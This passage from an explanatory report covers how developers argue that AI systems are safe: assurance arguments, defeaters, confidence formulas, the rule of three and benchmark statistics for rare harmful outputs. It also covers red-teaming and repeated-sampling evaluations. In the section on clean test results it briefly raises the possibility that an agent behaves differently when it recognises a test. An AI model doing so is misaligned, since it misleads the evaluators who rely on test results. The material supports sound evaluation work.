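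The developer puts evidence at the bottom of the argument in two steps. The first step states the measured result, such as that staff passed a shutdown drill. The second states what the result means, such as that staff would shut the model down in time in a real emergency. This second step needs a side-claim that the drill resembled real conditions.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the danger of merging the two steps with a story from the Second World War. Returning American planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, so the fuselage seemed to need armour more. The measurements were correct, but the statistician Abraham Wald saw that they came only from planes that had survived. Planes hit badly in the engines had not come back, so armour would help most on the engines.

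Every step in an Assurance 2.0 argument must be one of five standard kinds, so software can check that the parts fit together. People still have to judge whether each step is true.

### Weighing the evidence

The obvious way to judge evidence is to ask how probable the claim is once we have it. But the claim may have been just as probable beforehand, in which case the evidence contributed nothing. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, recommend also asking how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. I. J. Good, who developed the idea with Alan Turing while they were breaking codes during the war, measured this as

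log [ *P*(*E* | *C*) / *P*(*E* | not *C*) ],

where *P*(*E* | *C*) is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true. John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed another measure in 1952:

[ *P*(*E* | *C*) − *P*(*E* | not *C*) ] / [ *P*(*E* | *C*) + *P*(*E* | not *C*) ].

Both measures are positive when the evidence supports the claim, zero when it is irrelevant and negative when it counts against the claim. Good's measure has no upper limit, and the other runs from −1 to 1.

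A model of software testing in Bloomfield and Rushby's *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) shows why this matters. Its probabilities are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby say they are not realistic. In the model, correct software passes its tests 98.53% of the time and faulty software passes 33.07% of the time. A pass is about three times as likely if the software is correct, which gives 0.47 on Good's measure (using base-10 logarithms) and 0.50 on Kemeny and Oppenheim's. But a pass raises the chance that the software is correct only from 98.5% to 99.49%, and software that fails is still 59% likely to be correct.

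The weak part is the "test oracle", which testers use to tell right outputs from wrong ones. If testers go ahead only when they are highly confident that the specification is clear enough to test against, correct software passes 99.45% of the time and faulty software only 13.33%. The two measures then rise to 0.87 and 0.76 without any additional tests.

Evidence that seems to support a claim can count against it. Good showed this with an example in which you live in one of two worlds. The first has 100 ravens, all of them black. The second has 1,000 black ravens and one white one. Each also has a million other birds. You pick a bird at random and get a black raven. This is evidence against the claim that all ravens in your world are black, because you were about ten times more likely to pick a black raven in the second world, where the claim is false. Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure of how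 strongly evidence supports a claim comes to −0.82 here, and a negative value means the evidence counts against the claim.

The same reasoning helps to choose what evidence to gather next. A new result adds most when it would be surprising given the existing evidence alone, but unsurprising if the claim were true. After a long run of passes, another pass on similar tests is expected, so it adds little. Bloomfield and Rushby would prefer a different kind of evidence, such as static analysis, in which a program examines the code without running it.

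### Three ways to attack a claim

Suppose staff complete a shutdown drill in nine hours, and the developer concludes that they could take the model offline within a day in an emergency. Rushby, partly following the philosopher John Pollock, distinguishes three kinds of defeater that a reviewer might raise against this argument.

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. For example, the reviewer might find that a real shutdown last month took three days. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't establish the claim, even if the evidence is accurate, perhaps because staff knew about the drill in advance and would be slower under pressure. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence itself, such as a finding that the nine hours came from a drill on another model.

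Each objection calls for a different response. If a real shutdown took three days, the developer has to improve the procedure or give up the claim. An unannounced drill could resolve the objection about advance notice, and checking the records might be enough to resolve the one about the wrong model. Another announced drill on the right model would resolve only the objection about the wrong model.

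The reviewers record each defeater in the safety case, along with the argument for or against it. While a defeater stands, the claim it challenges and everything that rests on that claim count as unsupported. The claim counts as false only if the defeater is its exact negation, because a true claim can have a bad argument behind it. The developer can refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept the defeater as a residual doubt.

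Bloomfield and Rushby allow a residual doubt only if the risk from being wrong about it is small, given how likely the mistake is and the worst that could follow. Small doubts can add up, so the developer also has to count them. For example, a program that checks code may leave some warnings for people to resolve by hand, and ten such warnings might be acceptable where a hundred would not be.

Barrett and colleagues found this rule hard to apply to new types of cyberattack. In their example, some doubt remained about whether monitoring would detect every new type within a day. Before accepting that doubt, the developer would have to estimate the harm from an attack nobody has seen yet. But the case relied on monitoring because nobody could test the model for attacks that nobody understood. Barrett and colleagues suggested putting more effort into resilience, so that society could withstand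 an attack the developer had not foreseen.

People who build a safety case tend to look for support and overlook problems. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a separate team argue that the system is unsafe. Outside reviewers, such as those who examined a Google DeepMind safety case, can also look for doubts that its builders missed.

### Doubts that more testing can and cannot remove

Any set of tests is only a sample, so some doubt always remains about what was not tested. If this doubt alone made a safety case defeasible, no safety case that relied on tests could succeed. Rushby responds by separating two kinds of doubt.

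Graduated doubt shrinks as developers gather more evidence of the same kind. They can run more tests, cover more of the code or spend longer on review, and stop when the remaining doubt is small enough. They can also combine methods with different limitations. Tests can check many properties of a program but only on some runs, while static analysis can cover all runs but check only a few properties.

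Noetic doubt is doubt about whether the evidence bears on the claim at all. If the testers used a different version of the software than the one to be deployed, or cannot recognise a wrong output, their results may be worthless however many they collect. Rushby requires developers to eliminate noetic doubts and manage graduated ones.

A doubt is noetic if it would remain even with an unlimited supply of the same kind of evidence, all of it favourable. Measuring a million more returning planes would have made the figure for the fuselage extremely precise but provided no information about the planes that crashed.

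The AI agent with a 10% chance of being dangerous shows how much a small noetic doubt can matter. Its test catches a dangerous agent 80% of the time and wrongly fails a safe one 5% of the time. The doubt is an additional 5% chance that the program scoring the tests is broken and passes every agent.

| Passes in a row | Chance of danger if the scorer certainly works | Chance of danger if the scorer may be broken |
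|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.29% | 2.72% |
| 2 | 0.49% | 1.07% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.73% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 0.69% |
| 10 | practically 0 | 0.89% |
| 50 | practically 0 | 4.3% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 9.1% |

The first few passes lower the chance of danger in both cases. But when the scorer may be broken, that chance never falls below 0.69%, and it starts to rise after the fourth pass. A working scorer would fail even a safe agent about once in twenty tests, so a hundred passes in a row are strong evidence that the scorer is broken. If it is, the results are meaningless and the chance of danger is back to 10%. The developer should deploy only if the chance of danger is below 4.8%, which it is after three passes but not after a hundred.

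The developer could settle the matter with one check of a different kind, by giving the scorer a record of an agent deleting a customer's files. If the scorer flags it, the scorer isn't passing everything, and the middle column applies again.

The example also shows that people can give a noetic doubt a probability just as they can a graduated one, though different things reduce each. Many real doubts are a mixture of the two. For instance, if the agent only read files during testing, more such tests would reduce doubt about how it reads files but do little to reduce doubt about how it deletes them.

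### Has anyone thought of everything?

The most common complaint about indefeasibility is that it asks for the impossible, because nobody can be sure of having considered every defeater, including the "unknown unknowns". Rushby replies that developers can often divide a problem into parts that they can list completely. For example, if a system has three components that take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, and passing signals between them takes at most 1, the whole takes at most 10. The engineers built the system, so they know there is no fourth component.

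Nobody has a complete list of hazards, the ways a system can cause harm. Rushby therefore has the developer argue that the system is safe because it deals with every hazard on the list, and add a side-claim that the list is complete. The evidence for the side-claim is the analysts' method, the care they took and the method's track record.

Some critics worry instead that indefeasibility will encourage reviewers to raise endless far-fetched objections, and developers to pad their cases with answers to them. Rushby expects the opposite, because a good case records the answer to every credible objection. As the case nears completion, the developer can dismiss most later objections by pointing to an answer already there. This works well for objections that repeat or resemble earlier ones. When an objection raises a new issue, someone still has to decide whether it is credible enough to investigate,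 and a developer in a hurry has a motive to call it a nuisance.

The philosopher Carl Hempel raised a deeper problem about scientific laws. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in its temperature, but not if something rigid encases part of it or someone is hammering one end flat. The list of such exceptions, which Hempel called provisos, has no obvious end. If even the laws of physics hold only "other things being equal", a safety argument that depends on them can hardly be called deductive.

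Other philosophers have rejected Hempel's argument, but Rushby's answer doesn't depend on whether they are right. He treats provisos like hazards, so the developer states the assumptions and gives evidence that no others are needed, in effect telling reviewers that "this is where we make our stand". He accepts that nobody can be certain the assumptions are complete, but prefers this approach to an argument that allows unnamed exceptions.

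Rushby insists that this "is not a trick", but it resembles one in that anybody can make a weak argument valid by adding the premise that nothing else can go wrong. Adding that premise moves the doubt out of the reasoning without reducing it. The move is still useful, because the developer now has to provide evidence for a specific premise, and reviewers know where to attack the argument.

How far the doubt then shrinks depends on the evidence. In civil aviation, Rushby knows of no catastrophic failure attributed to software that met the highest level of the industry's software standard. He maintains this is still true after the Boeing 737 Max crashes, because the flight-control software involved had, as far as he knows, met its requirements. The requirements themselves were wrong. Even perfect reasoning about whether software meets its requirements cannot reveal a hazard that those requirements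 leave out.

Doubt about a hazard list is partly graduated, because analysts who spend longer usually find more hazards. But if their method cannot represent some type of hazard, they won't find it by spending longer, and the remaining doubt is noetic. A good track record is evidence that a method rarely has such blind spots, but only for systems like those in the record. Rushby himself says that learned systems challenge the approach.

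### Putting a number on confidence

Two sound arguments can differ in strength, and decision-makers would like to know by how much. Early versions of Assurance 2.0 offered two rules for calculating confidence in a conclusion from confidence in its supporting claims. The product rule multiplies the confidence figures for the claims, which is correct if the claims are independent. Under the sum-of-doubts rule, doubt is 1 minus confidence, and doubt in the conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts in the claims. This rule holds however the claims are related, although Barrett and colleagues wrote that it also assumes independence.

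The seven-day claim depends on seven judgements: three about how well the evidence supports each smaller claim, three about the side-claims attached to that evidence, and one about the side-claim that there are no delays. With the illustrative starting figures, the product rule gave a confidence of about 20%. The doubts added up to more than 100%, so the sum-of-doubts rule guaranteed nothing.

They then worked out what it would take to reach 95%. If all seven judgements have the same confidence *p*, the product rule requires

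*p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* = 0.9927,

and the sum-of-doubts rule requires

7*p* − 6 = 0.95, so *p* = 0.9929.

Both come to about 99.3%, which Barrett and colleagues thought would be extremely difficult to reach for any of the seven. The full safety case would be much larger, and by the product rule, a case with seventy such parts would need about 99.93% for each.

Barrett and colleagues put confidence at 48% for detecting an attack, 81% for revising the safety case and 56% for removing the model, which multiply to 21.8%. This low result follows from the structure of the argument, because the developer meets the seven-day limit only if every stage works, so doubt about any stage lowers the overall confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby later confirmed that multiplication is exactly right here, because the confidence in each stage already assumes that the earlier ones succeeded.

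In other cases, both rules can give absurd results. If a developer deletes some evidence along with the part of the argument it supports, the calculated confidence in the conclusion goes up.

NASA's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve techniques and found little evidence that any would give trustworthy results in practice. Their proponents usually offered an illustrative example instead of an experiment or a historical study. Graydon and Holloway altered such examples and made the techniques produce implausible answers. In one example, a system is safe if it eliminates two hazards and the list of hazards is complete. With 85% confidence in the list, confidence in safety came to 89.5%. When they cut confidence in the list to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%.

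Another counterexample involves averaging confidence across claims. Two claims with confidence of 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the developer splits the first into ten smaller claims, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole. That reply is fair when the smaller claims divide up one body of evidence, but listing separate hazards individually doesn't make them more doubtful.

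By August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby had stopped recommending the two older rules for general use, and in December they published a new method. Assessors first check that the argument is logically sound and that someone has dealt with its defeaters. They then choose a formula for each step according to how its claims support the conclusion, and multiply the result by their confidence in the side-claim. In the example with two hazards, 85% confidence in the list would give 76.5% confidence in safety. If confidence in the list were 0.01%, the assessors would reject the case before calculating anything.

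The choice of formula makes a large difference. Bloomfield and Rushby compare the possibilities for three claims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the claims support the conclusion | Formula | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their relationship is unknown | Sum of doubts | At least 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Product | 61.2% |
| Each builds on the ones before | Product, with later claims at 89% and 95% if the earlier ones hold | 76.1% |
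| Each covers an equal, separate part of the problem | Average | 85% |
| The strongest covers everything the others cover | Highest figure | 90% |
| Each is an independent check on the whole conclusion | Product of doubts, subtracted from 1 | 99.7% |

The highest result depends on the checks failing independently, which is hard to establish. If two checks each give 49% confidence, the formula gives a combined 74%. The true figure could be anywhere from 49%, if the checks address the same doubts, to 98%, if they address entirely different ones.

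The average can also mislead. In another example, one hazard accounts for 60% of the risk, a second for 30% and everything else for 10%. Confidence that the system can deal with them is 90%, 95% and 80% respectively, so the weighted average is 90.5%. That is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the system copes with whichever problem arises, but confidence that it can cope with all of them cannot exceed 80%, the lowest of the three. Bloomfield and Rushby rely on the earlier logical check to remove clearly doubtful claims, so assessors must decide whether 80% confidence is low enough to remove a claim.

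Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby put logical soundness and the search for defeaters first, and use numbers mainly to compare arguments and decide where to spend effort. Rough figures can be good enough for those purposes. In the seven-day example, perfect detection would raise overall confidence from 21.8% to 45.4%, while perfect revision of the safety case would raise it only to 26.9%, so a developer with time to improve only one should work on detection.

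## What clean test results can show

Developers usually hope to support a safety claim with a clean result, meaning that the harmful behaviour never appeared in testing. The AI agent that may soon carry out a million tasks a day completed 10,000 test tasks without a severe failure. Even assuming, for now, that the test tasks are a fair sample of the real ones and that the agent behaves the same when it recognises a test, this result is weaker evidence of safety than most people would guess.

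### The rule of three

Let *p* be the share of tasks on which the agent fails severely. It gets through one task safely with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent tasks with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were high, a clean result would be very unlikely, so a clean result counts against high values of *p*. The usual cut-off is the value at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

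(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand made it widely known in 1983 with a medical article called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

For the agent, the 95% upper bound is 3 severe failures in 10,000 tasks, or 300 a day at a million tasks a day. The true number may well be zero, but the tests can't rule out 200. A developer who could tolerate one severe failure a year would need about 1.1 billion clean tasks for the same confidence, or three years of the agent's planned work.

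Extra confidence takes comparatively few additional tests. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence replaces the 3 with 6.9, so it takes 2.3 times as many tests, whereas lowering the bound on the failure rate a hundredfold takes a hundred times as many. If the agent had failed once in its 10,000 tasks, the bound would have been 4.7 in 10,000, and the developer would have needed about 5,800 more tasks without another failure to bring it back to 3 in 10,000.

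The 95% bound doesn't directly give the chance of trouble on the first day. For that we need a view of the agent from before the tests. Someone who began by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would, after *n* clean tasks, give the next *m* tasks a probability of

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

of being clean too. So 10,000 clean tasks make it an even bet that the next 10,000 will be clean, and leave only a 1% chance of getting through the first day without a severe failure. This starting point is too gloomy for most real systems, since few people think an agent is as likely to wreck 90% of its tasks as 1%. Someone with good reasons to expect a low failure rate will end up more optimistic, but much of that optimism will then come from those reasons and not from the tests.

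### Why testing can't show extreme reliability

Aviation engineers ran into this problem decades ago. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system allowed one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before it failed. They worked out how long testers should expect to wait for a single failure:

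| Copies under test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Testers of expensive flight computers could rarely afford more than ten copies. By the rule of three, those copies would need a combined running time of about three times the target mean time between failures, without a single failure, to support the target with 95% confidence.

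Some engineers hoped to show by extrapolation that a program met its reliability target. They would test the program until it failed, fix the bug, test again, and use the lengthening gaps between failures to predict how reliable the final version was. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability fell from 98% per input to under 0.08% as testers removed its first few bugs. If the trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

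They found one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs. A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second, so it has to be almost perfect on each. If a system received only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could show in about 16 months that it met the same reliability target.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why testing brings diminishing returns. In data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Once they are fixed, each remaining bug takes longer to find, and fixing it helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults would each cause an error only once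 in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so evidence from before the repair doesn't fully apply to the repaired system.

Targets as strict as one failure in a billion hours can be justified, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But Littlewood and Strigini concluded that "no solution exists, at present" for showing that complex software meets such targets.

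Looking back almost two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that others had credited them with a fixed limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. They had meant only that every method has a limit, which depends on the system and the budget. Faster computers had since made much longer tests possible. But with enough tests, the main doubt shifts from the sample size to whether the testing software, and its way of telling right outputs from wrong ones, can be trusted. They suggested that regulators who can't get the evidence can refuse the system, accept it with limited confidence, or openly set a less demanding target for its first years of service.

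AI agents are easier to test than flight computers in one way, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. But if each task cost ten cents to run and check, 1.1 billion clean tasks would cost $110 million, and the developer would have to start again for the next version. The same arithmetic applies to the miles driverless cars would have to cover.

### How far a clean result shifts the odds

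The rule of three gives a bound but doesn't say how much the tests should change anyone's mind. For that, Kaur compares two possible models. One has an unacceptable harm rate *p*, and the other has half that rate. A clean result on *n* prompts is likelier from the safer model, by a factor of

[ (1 − *p*/2) / (1 − *p*) ]ⁿ.

This is a likelihood ratio, whose logarithm I. J. Good used to measure evidence. The table applies Kaur's formula to 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, with even starting odds between the two models.

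| Harm rate of the worse model | Chance it is the worse model after a clean result | Chance after exactly one harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| 1 in 200 | 21.3% | 35.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 43.5% | 60.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49.4% | 66.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 49.9% | 66.6% |

In the first row, the worse model would have produced about five harmful outputs on average, so seeing none is strong evidence that the model is the safer one, and even seeing one favors that conclusion. In the last row, both models would almost certainly have passed, so passing is almost no evidence either way, while one harmful output doubles the odds that the model is the worse one. Critics who call safety benchmarks worthless are therefore right only about rare harms.

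Kaur defines the "evidential ceiling" as the most that any single result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. As an illustration, she sets a developer's budget at 100,000 independent trials. A clean result has to shift even odds a hundredfold to leave about a 1% chance of the worse model. That takes 915 prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 100, 92,097 at 1 in 10,000, which is just within that budget, and 921,028 at 1 in 100,000, which is well over it. She argues that for harms that rare, the field should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

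The choice of comparison model matters a good deal for common harms and hardly at all for rare ones. A model with half the harm rate is hard to tell from the original. If the alternative is instead a model that never does harm, 520 clean prompts shift the odds by a factor of 186 in the first row, up from 14, but by a factor of only 1.005 in the last row.

A better way around the ceiling is to use tests that separate safe from unsafe models more sharply. For example, a team of experts might spend a week trying to make a model misbehave, and succeed with 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to lower the odds as much if the worse model's harm rate were 1 in 1,000. If a second team succeeds with 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, its failure lowers the odds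 only by a factor of 1.5, even though its success rate against unsafe models is the same. To tell which kind of team they have hired, developers need to try its methods on a model they know to be unsafe and on one that is acceptable. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build models they know to be unsafe but almost never publish the success rate against them, and that the rate for acceptable models is even harder to estimate.

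### When 10,000 tests are not 10,000 tests

Both the rule of three and Kaur's ceiling treat the tests as independent. Real test sets often contain many variations on a few themes, and an agent that handles one variation safely will probably handle the others. The usual correction divides the number of tests by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of variations on each theme and *ρ* is how strongly their results correlate, from 0 to 1. If the agent's 10,000 tasks were 1,000 themes with ten variations each, and the correlation was 0.1, they would be worth about 5,300 independent tasks. The bound would rise from 300 severe failures a day to about 570. If all the variations on a theme always came out the same way, there would really be only 1,000 tests, and the bound would be 3,000 a day. Kaur warns that the correction is only approximate, but its direction is not in doubt.

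If an expert attacks a system a hundred times and bases each attempt on the result of the last, the hundred attempts count as one independent trial. A second trial requires someone else to start from scratch.

Kaur also found an ambiguity in the published report on Claude 2, an early model from the AI company Anthropic. Testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 responses in total, and flagged four of the prompts. The report doesn't give the number of harmful responses, which is needed to support a safety claim because users receive responses.

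### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may comply the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five fairly small open models 313 harmful requests, without tricks to bypass the models' safety training. They first took one answer to each, always using the model's most probable next word, and then sampled 10,000 answers at random.

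| Model | Requests with a harmful answer in one run | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More sampling can also change how models rank. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but it gave them to more requests than Qwen2.5-7B once there were over 1,000 samples per request.

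These figures are somewhat uncertain because another model judged the answers. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 and each request is run 10,000 times, it will flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even when the model always refuses. A judge that is accurate enough for single runs may therefore make far too many errors when each request is run 10,000 times.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran 90 prompts on four models, first three times each and then up to 100 times. Every model had fewer failure-free prompts in the longer test. Some decline was inevitable, since a prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 97% chance of running three times without failure and a 37% chance of running 100 times without failure. The estimated failure rates are more informative, but they depended heavily on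 what counted as a failure. One model failed 4 times as often as another if only harmful answers counted, and 11 times as often if failures to refuse counted too.

The developer of the agent would have estimated its average failure rate less accurately by running fewer tasks and repeating each one. Running 10,000 different tasks once each gives a better estimate than running 100 tasks 100 times each, because repeats of a task share its peculiarities. Repetition is useful when the worst tasks matter more than the average, for example because an attacker can send the same request until it works.

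Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues found a way to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer from fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collect harmful answers from it, and then correct for how much rarer each answer would be in the original. For example, if the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer half the time and the original gives it once in 10,000, 500 samples from the unsafe version will include it about 250 times. Each occurrence counts as only 0.0002, the original's probability of giving the answer divided by the unsafe version's. The total is therefore 0.05, and dividing by the 500 samples gives 0.0001, which matches the original's rate. With 500 samples from the original, there is a 95% chance of never seeing the answer at all.

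This method, called importance sampling, matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It needs access to the model's internals, and its estimates can be badly wrong if the unsafe version rarely gives the kinds of harmful answer the original gives. Each estimate also applies to only one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

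### Estimating failures nobody has seen

Suppose the agent's 10,000 test tasks produced no severe failures but 60 minor ones, which the testers sorted into nine kinds. Five kinds occurred 30, 14, 5, 4 and 3 times, and the other four occurred once each. How likely is the next task to reveal a tenth kind?

In 1953, Good published an answer that built on an idea of Alan Turing's. His estimate is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once divided by the number of tests, which here is 4 in 10,000. The reasoning is that a task placed last would have revealed a new kind of failure only if no other task had shown that kind. This is true of four of the 10,000 tasks, so a last task chosen at random would have revealed a new kind 4 times in 10,000.

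At a million tasks a day, the agent would fail in unfamiliar ways about 400 times a day. The Good-Turing estimate doesn't measure how severe those failures would be, but it gives a developer good reason to keep testing.

The computer scientist Marcel Böhme applied the idea to software testing in *STADS* (2018). He studied fuzzing, in which one program feeds another huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to try to make it crash. Ecologists had used similar estimates to judge how many species they had missed in a forest, and Böhme treated the different paths an input can take through a program as species. If millions of inputs have caused no crash and almost none of the latest ones take a new path, the next input is unlikely to crash the program, because a crash would usually involve a path the tester hasn't seen.

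A developer who counts only severe failures, and has seen none, gets a Good-Turing estimate of zero, which is far too optimistic. It is better to count something that varies even when nothing goes wrong, such as the sequence of tools the agent uses. If one task in 50 still involves a new sequence, there is a lot of behavior testers haven't seen.

How quickly an agent stops meeting new situations depends on its job. Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, studied an agent that helps phone customers. They reduced each moment of a conversation to the few facts that determined the agent's next decision, such as which checks it had already made. Customers kept wording things in new ways, but on new tasks the agent almost never met a new combination of facts. Other language models played the customers, though, and may vary less than real people do. When an agent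 was fixing software, most of its work was writing the edits, and a short list of facts determined few of its steps. The estimate also depends on how finely testers divide what they see, because nothing looks new if the categories are broad enough.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used another method to forecast rare behaviour from clean results. They measured the probability that each test query would produce the harmful behaviour, even when it never did. Two models may both refuse 1,000 dangerous requests, but if the worst request has a one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding with one model and a one-in-a-hundred chance with the other, the second model is much more likely to produce harmful behaviour in later use.

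The method relies on the highest of these probabilities following a regular trend as the number of queries grows. For example, the worst query in 100 might have a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the worst in 1,000 a probability of 10⁻⁴, half the exponent. If the exponent halves with every tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 should have a probability of 10⁻², and the worst in 100,000 about 10⁻¹, or one in ten. Jones and colleagues fitted such a trend to the ten highest probabilities in each test set and extended it to larger numbers of queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict record floods, gives reasons to expect such a trend.

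Researchers checked the forecasts by generating 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. When they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000, 86% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst ten.

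A forecast with a margin of a factor of ten is imprecise, but it is much better than no forecast. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses every other way of giving the same information. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and searched them for a telltale keyword. In that experiment, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed on more than half of attempts.

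For the agent, going from 10,000 test tasks to a million is a hundredfold extrapolation, which is within the range Jones and colleagues tried. Going to the 365 million tasks it handles in a year is a 36,500-fold extrapolation, well beyond that range. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, which isn't true when attackers learn from their failures.

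### When to stop

A developer whose agent fails during testing will normally fix the fault and restart the test. Suppose the fixes don't work and the agent still fails an average of 3 times in 10,000 tasks. Each new run of 10,000 tasks then has a 5% chance of being clean, and after 14 runs the chance of at least one clean run is just over 50%. Someone who sees only the clean run is likely to overestimate the agent's reliability.

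Testers who keep checking their results and stop as soon as they like them are more likely to be misled by chance. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) discusses this habit, known as peeking. If two models are equally good, a single comparison at the usual 5% significance level will wrongly show a difference 5% of the time. A tester who checks after each fifth of the data and stops at the first significant difference will find one about 14% of the time, because each of the five checks can produce a false positive.

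Sequential methods correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. Under a scheme the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977, a tester who plans five looks uses a significance level of about 1.6% at each, which keeps the overall error rate at 5%. The tester has to fix the number of looks in advance but can stop early when the answer is clear. Arviv and colleagues applied the scheme to the results of 206 models that answer questions about images. Stopping once each score was known to within 2.5 points cut the cost by 80%.

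Many Bayesians would object that peeking at the results before deciding when to stop does no harm, because the odds after 10,000 clean tasks are the same whether the tester planned to stop there or stopped on a whim. This is right as long as the tester counts every result and began with reasonable odds. It does not excuse the developer who throws away 13 failed runs, and it is of little use to a regulator who has to rely on someone else's starting odds.

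The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built a Bayesian tool called optstop for deciding when to stop testing. According to *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), the tool repeatedly estimates a model's success rate and the range that probably contains it. Testing stops when the range is narrow enough, by default 5 percentage points or less, or has almost stopped shrinking. In nine trials on public benchmarks, optstop would have cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% while changing the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

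Stopping early is riskiest when a model rarely succeeds at something dangerous. As AISI's *Optimal stopping* puts it, "a single rare success can be the whole point of the test." But repeated runs without a success quickly narrow the range of plausible success rates. In a simple textbook model, about 80 such runs narrow it to below 5 percentage points. When the estimated success rate is under 1%, the tool therefore treats the range as five times wider than it is, which raises the requirement to about 420 runs by the same textbook calculation.

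Even 420 clean runs leave an upper bound of about 0.7% on the failure rate, by the rule of three. That is precise enough for measuring what a model can usually do, but far too imprecise to support a claim that something happens less than once in 100,000 tasks. None of the nine trials had a success rate low enough to activate the safeguard, though Pilditch tested it separately. A developer who wants to rule out rare harm has to set a much narrower target than the default, and will then save far fewer runs. Deciding whether the extra runs are worth doing requires estimating the value of the information they would provide, which a rule based only on precision doesn't include.

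A stopping rule can also give no verdict. For the medical benchmark *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026), a general practitioner, tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which vaccines the government pays for. He fixed a rule before running any model. The models would fail if the whole 95% interval for the best model's accuracy lay below 90%, and pass if it all lay above 90%. If the interval included 90%, he would write more questions.

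In July 2026 the best of the first ten models scored clearly below the threshold and failed. In September a newer model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, did much better. Epstein had also repaired some of the scoring, which had marked "the entire limb" wrong because the answer key had an underscore between the words. The new model's score is now 127 out of 137 scored questions, or 92.7%, with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%. By then Epstein had raised the threshold to 95%, because he thought one error in ten was too many for a clinical rule. He made this change after seeing results, which fixing a threshold in advance is meant to prevent. In this case the result is undecided under either threshold, because the interval includes both.

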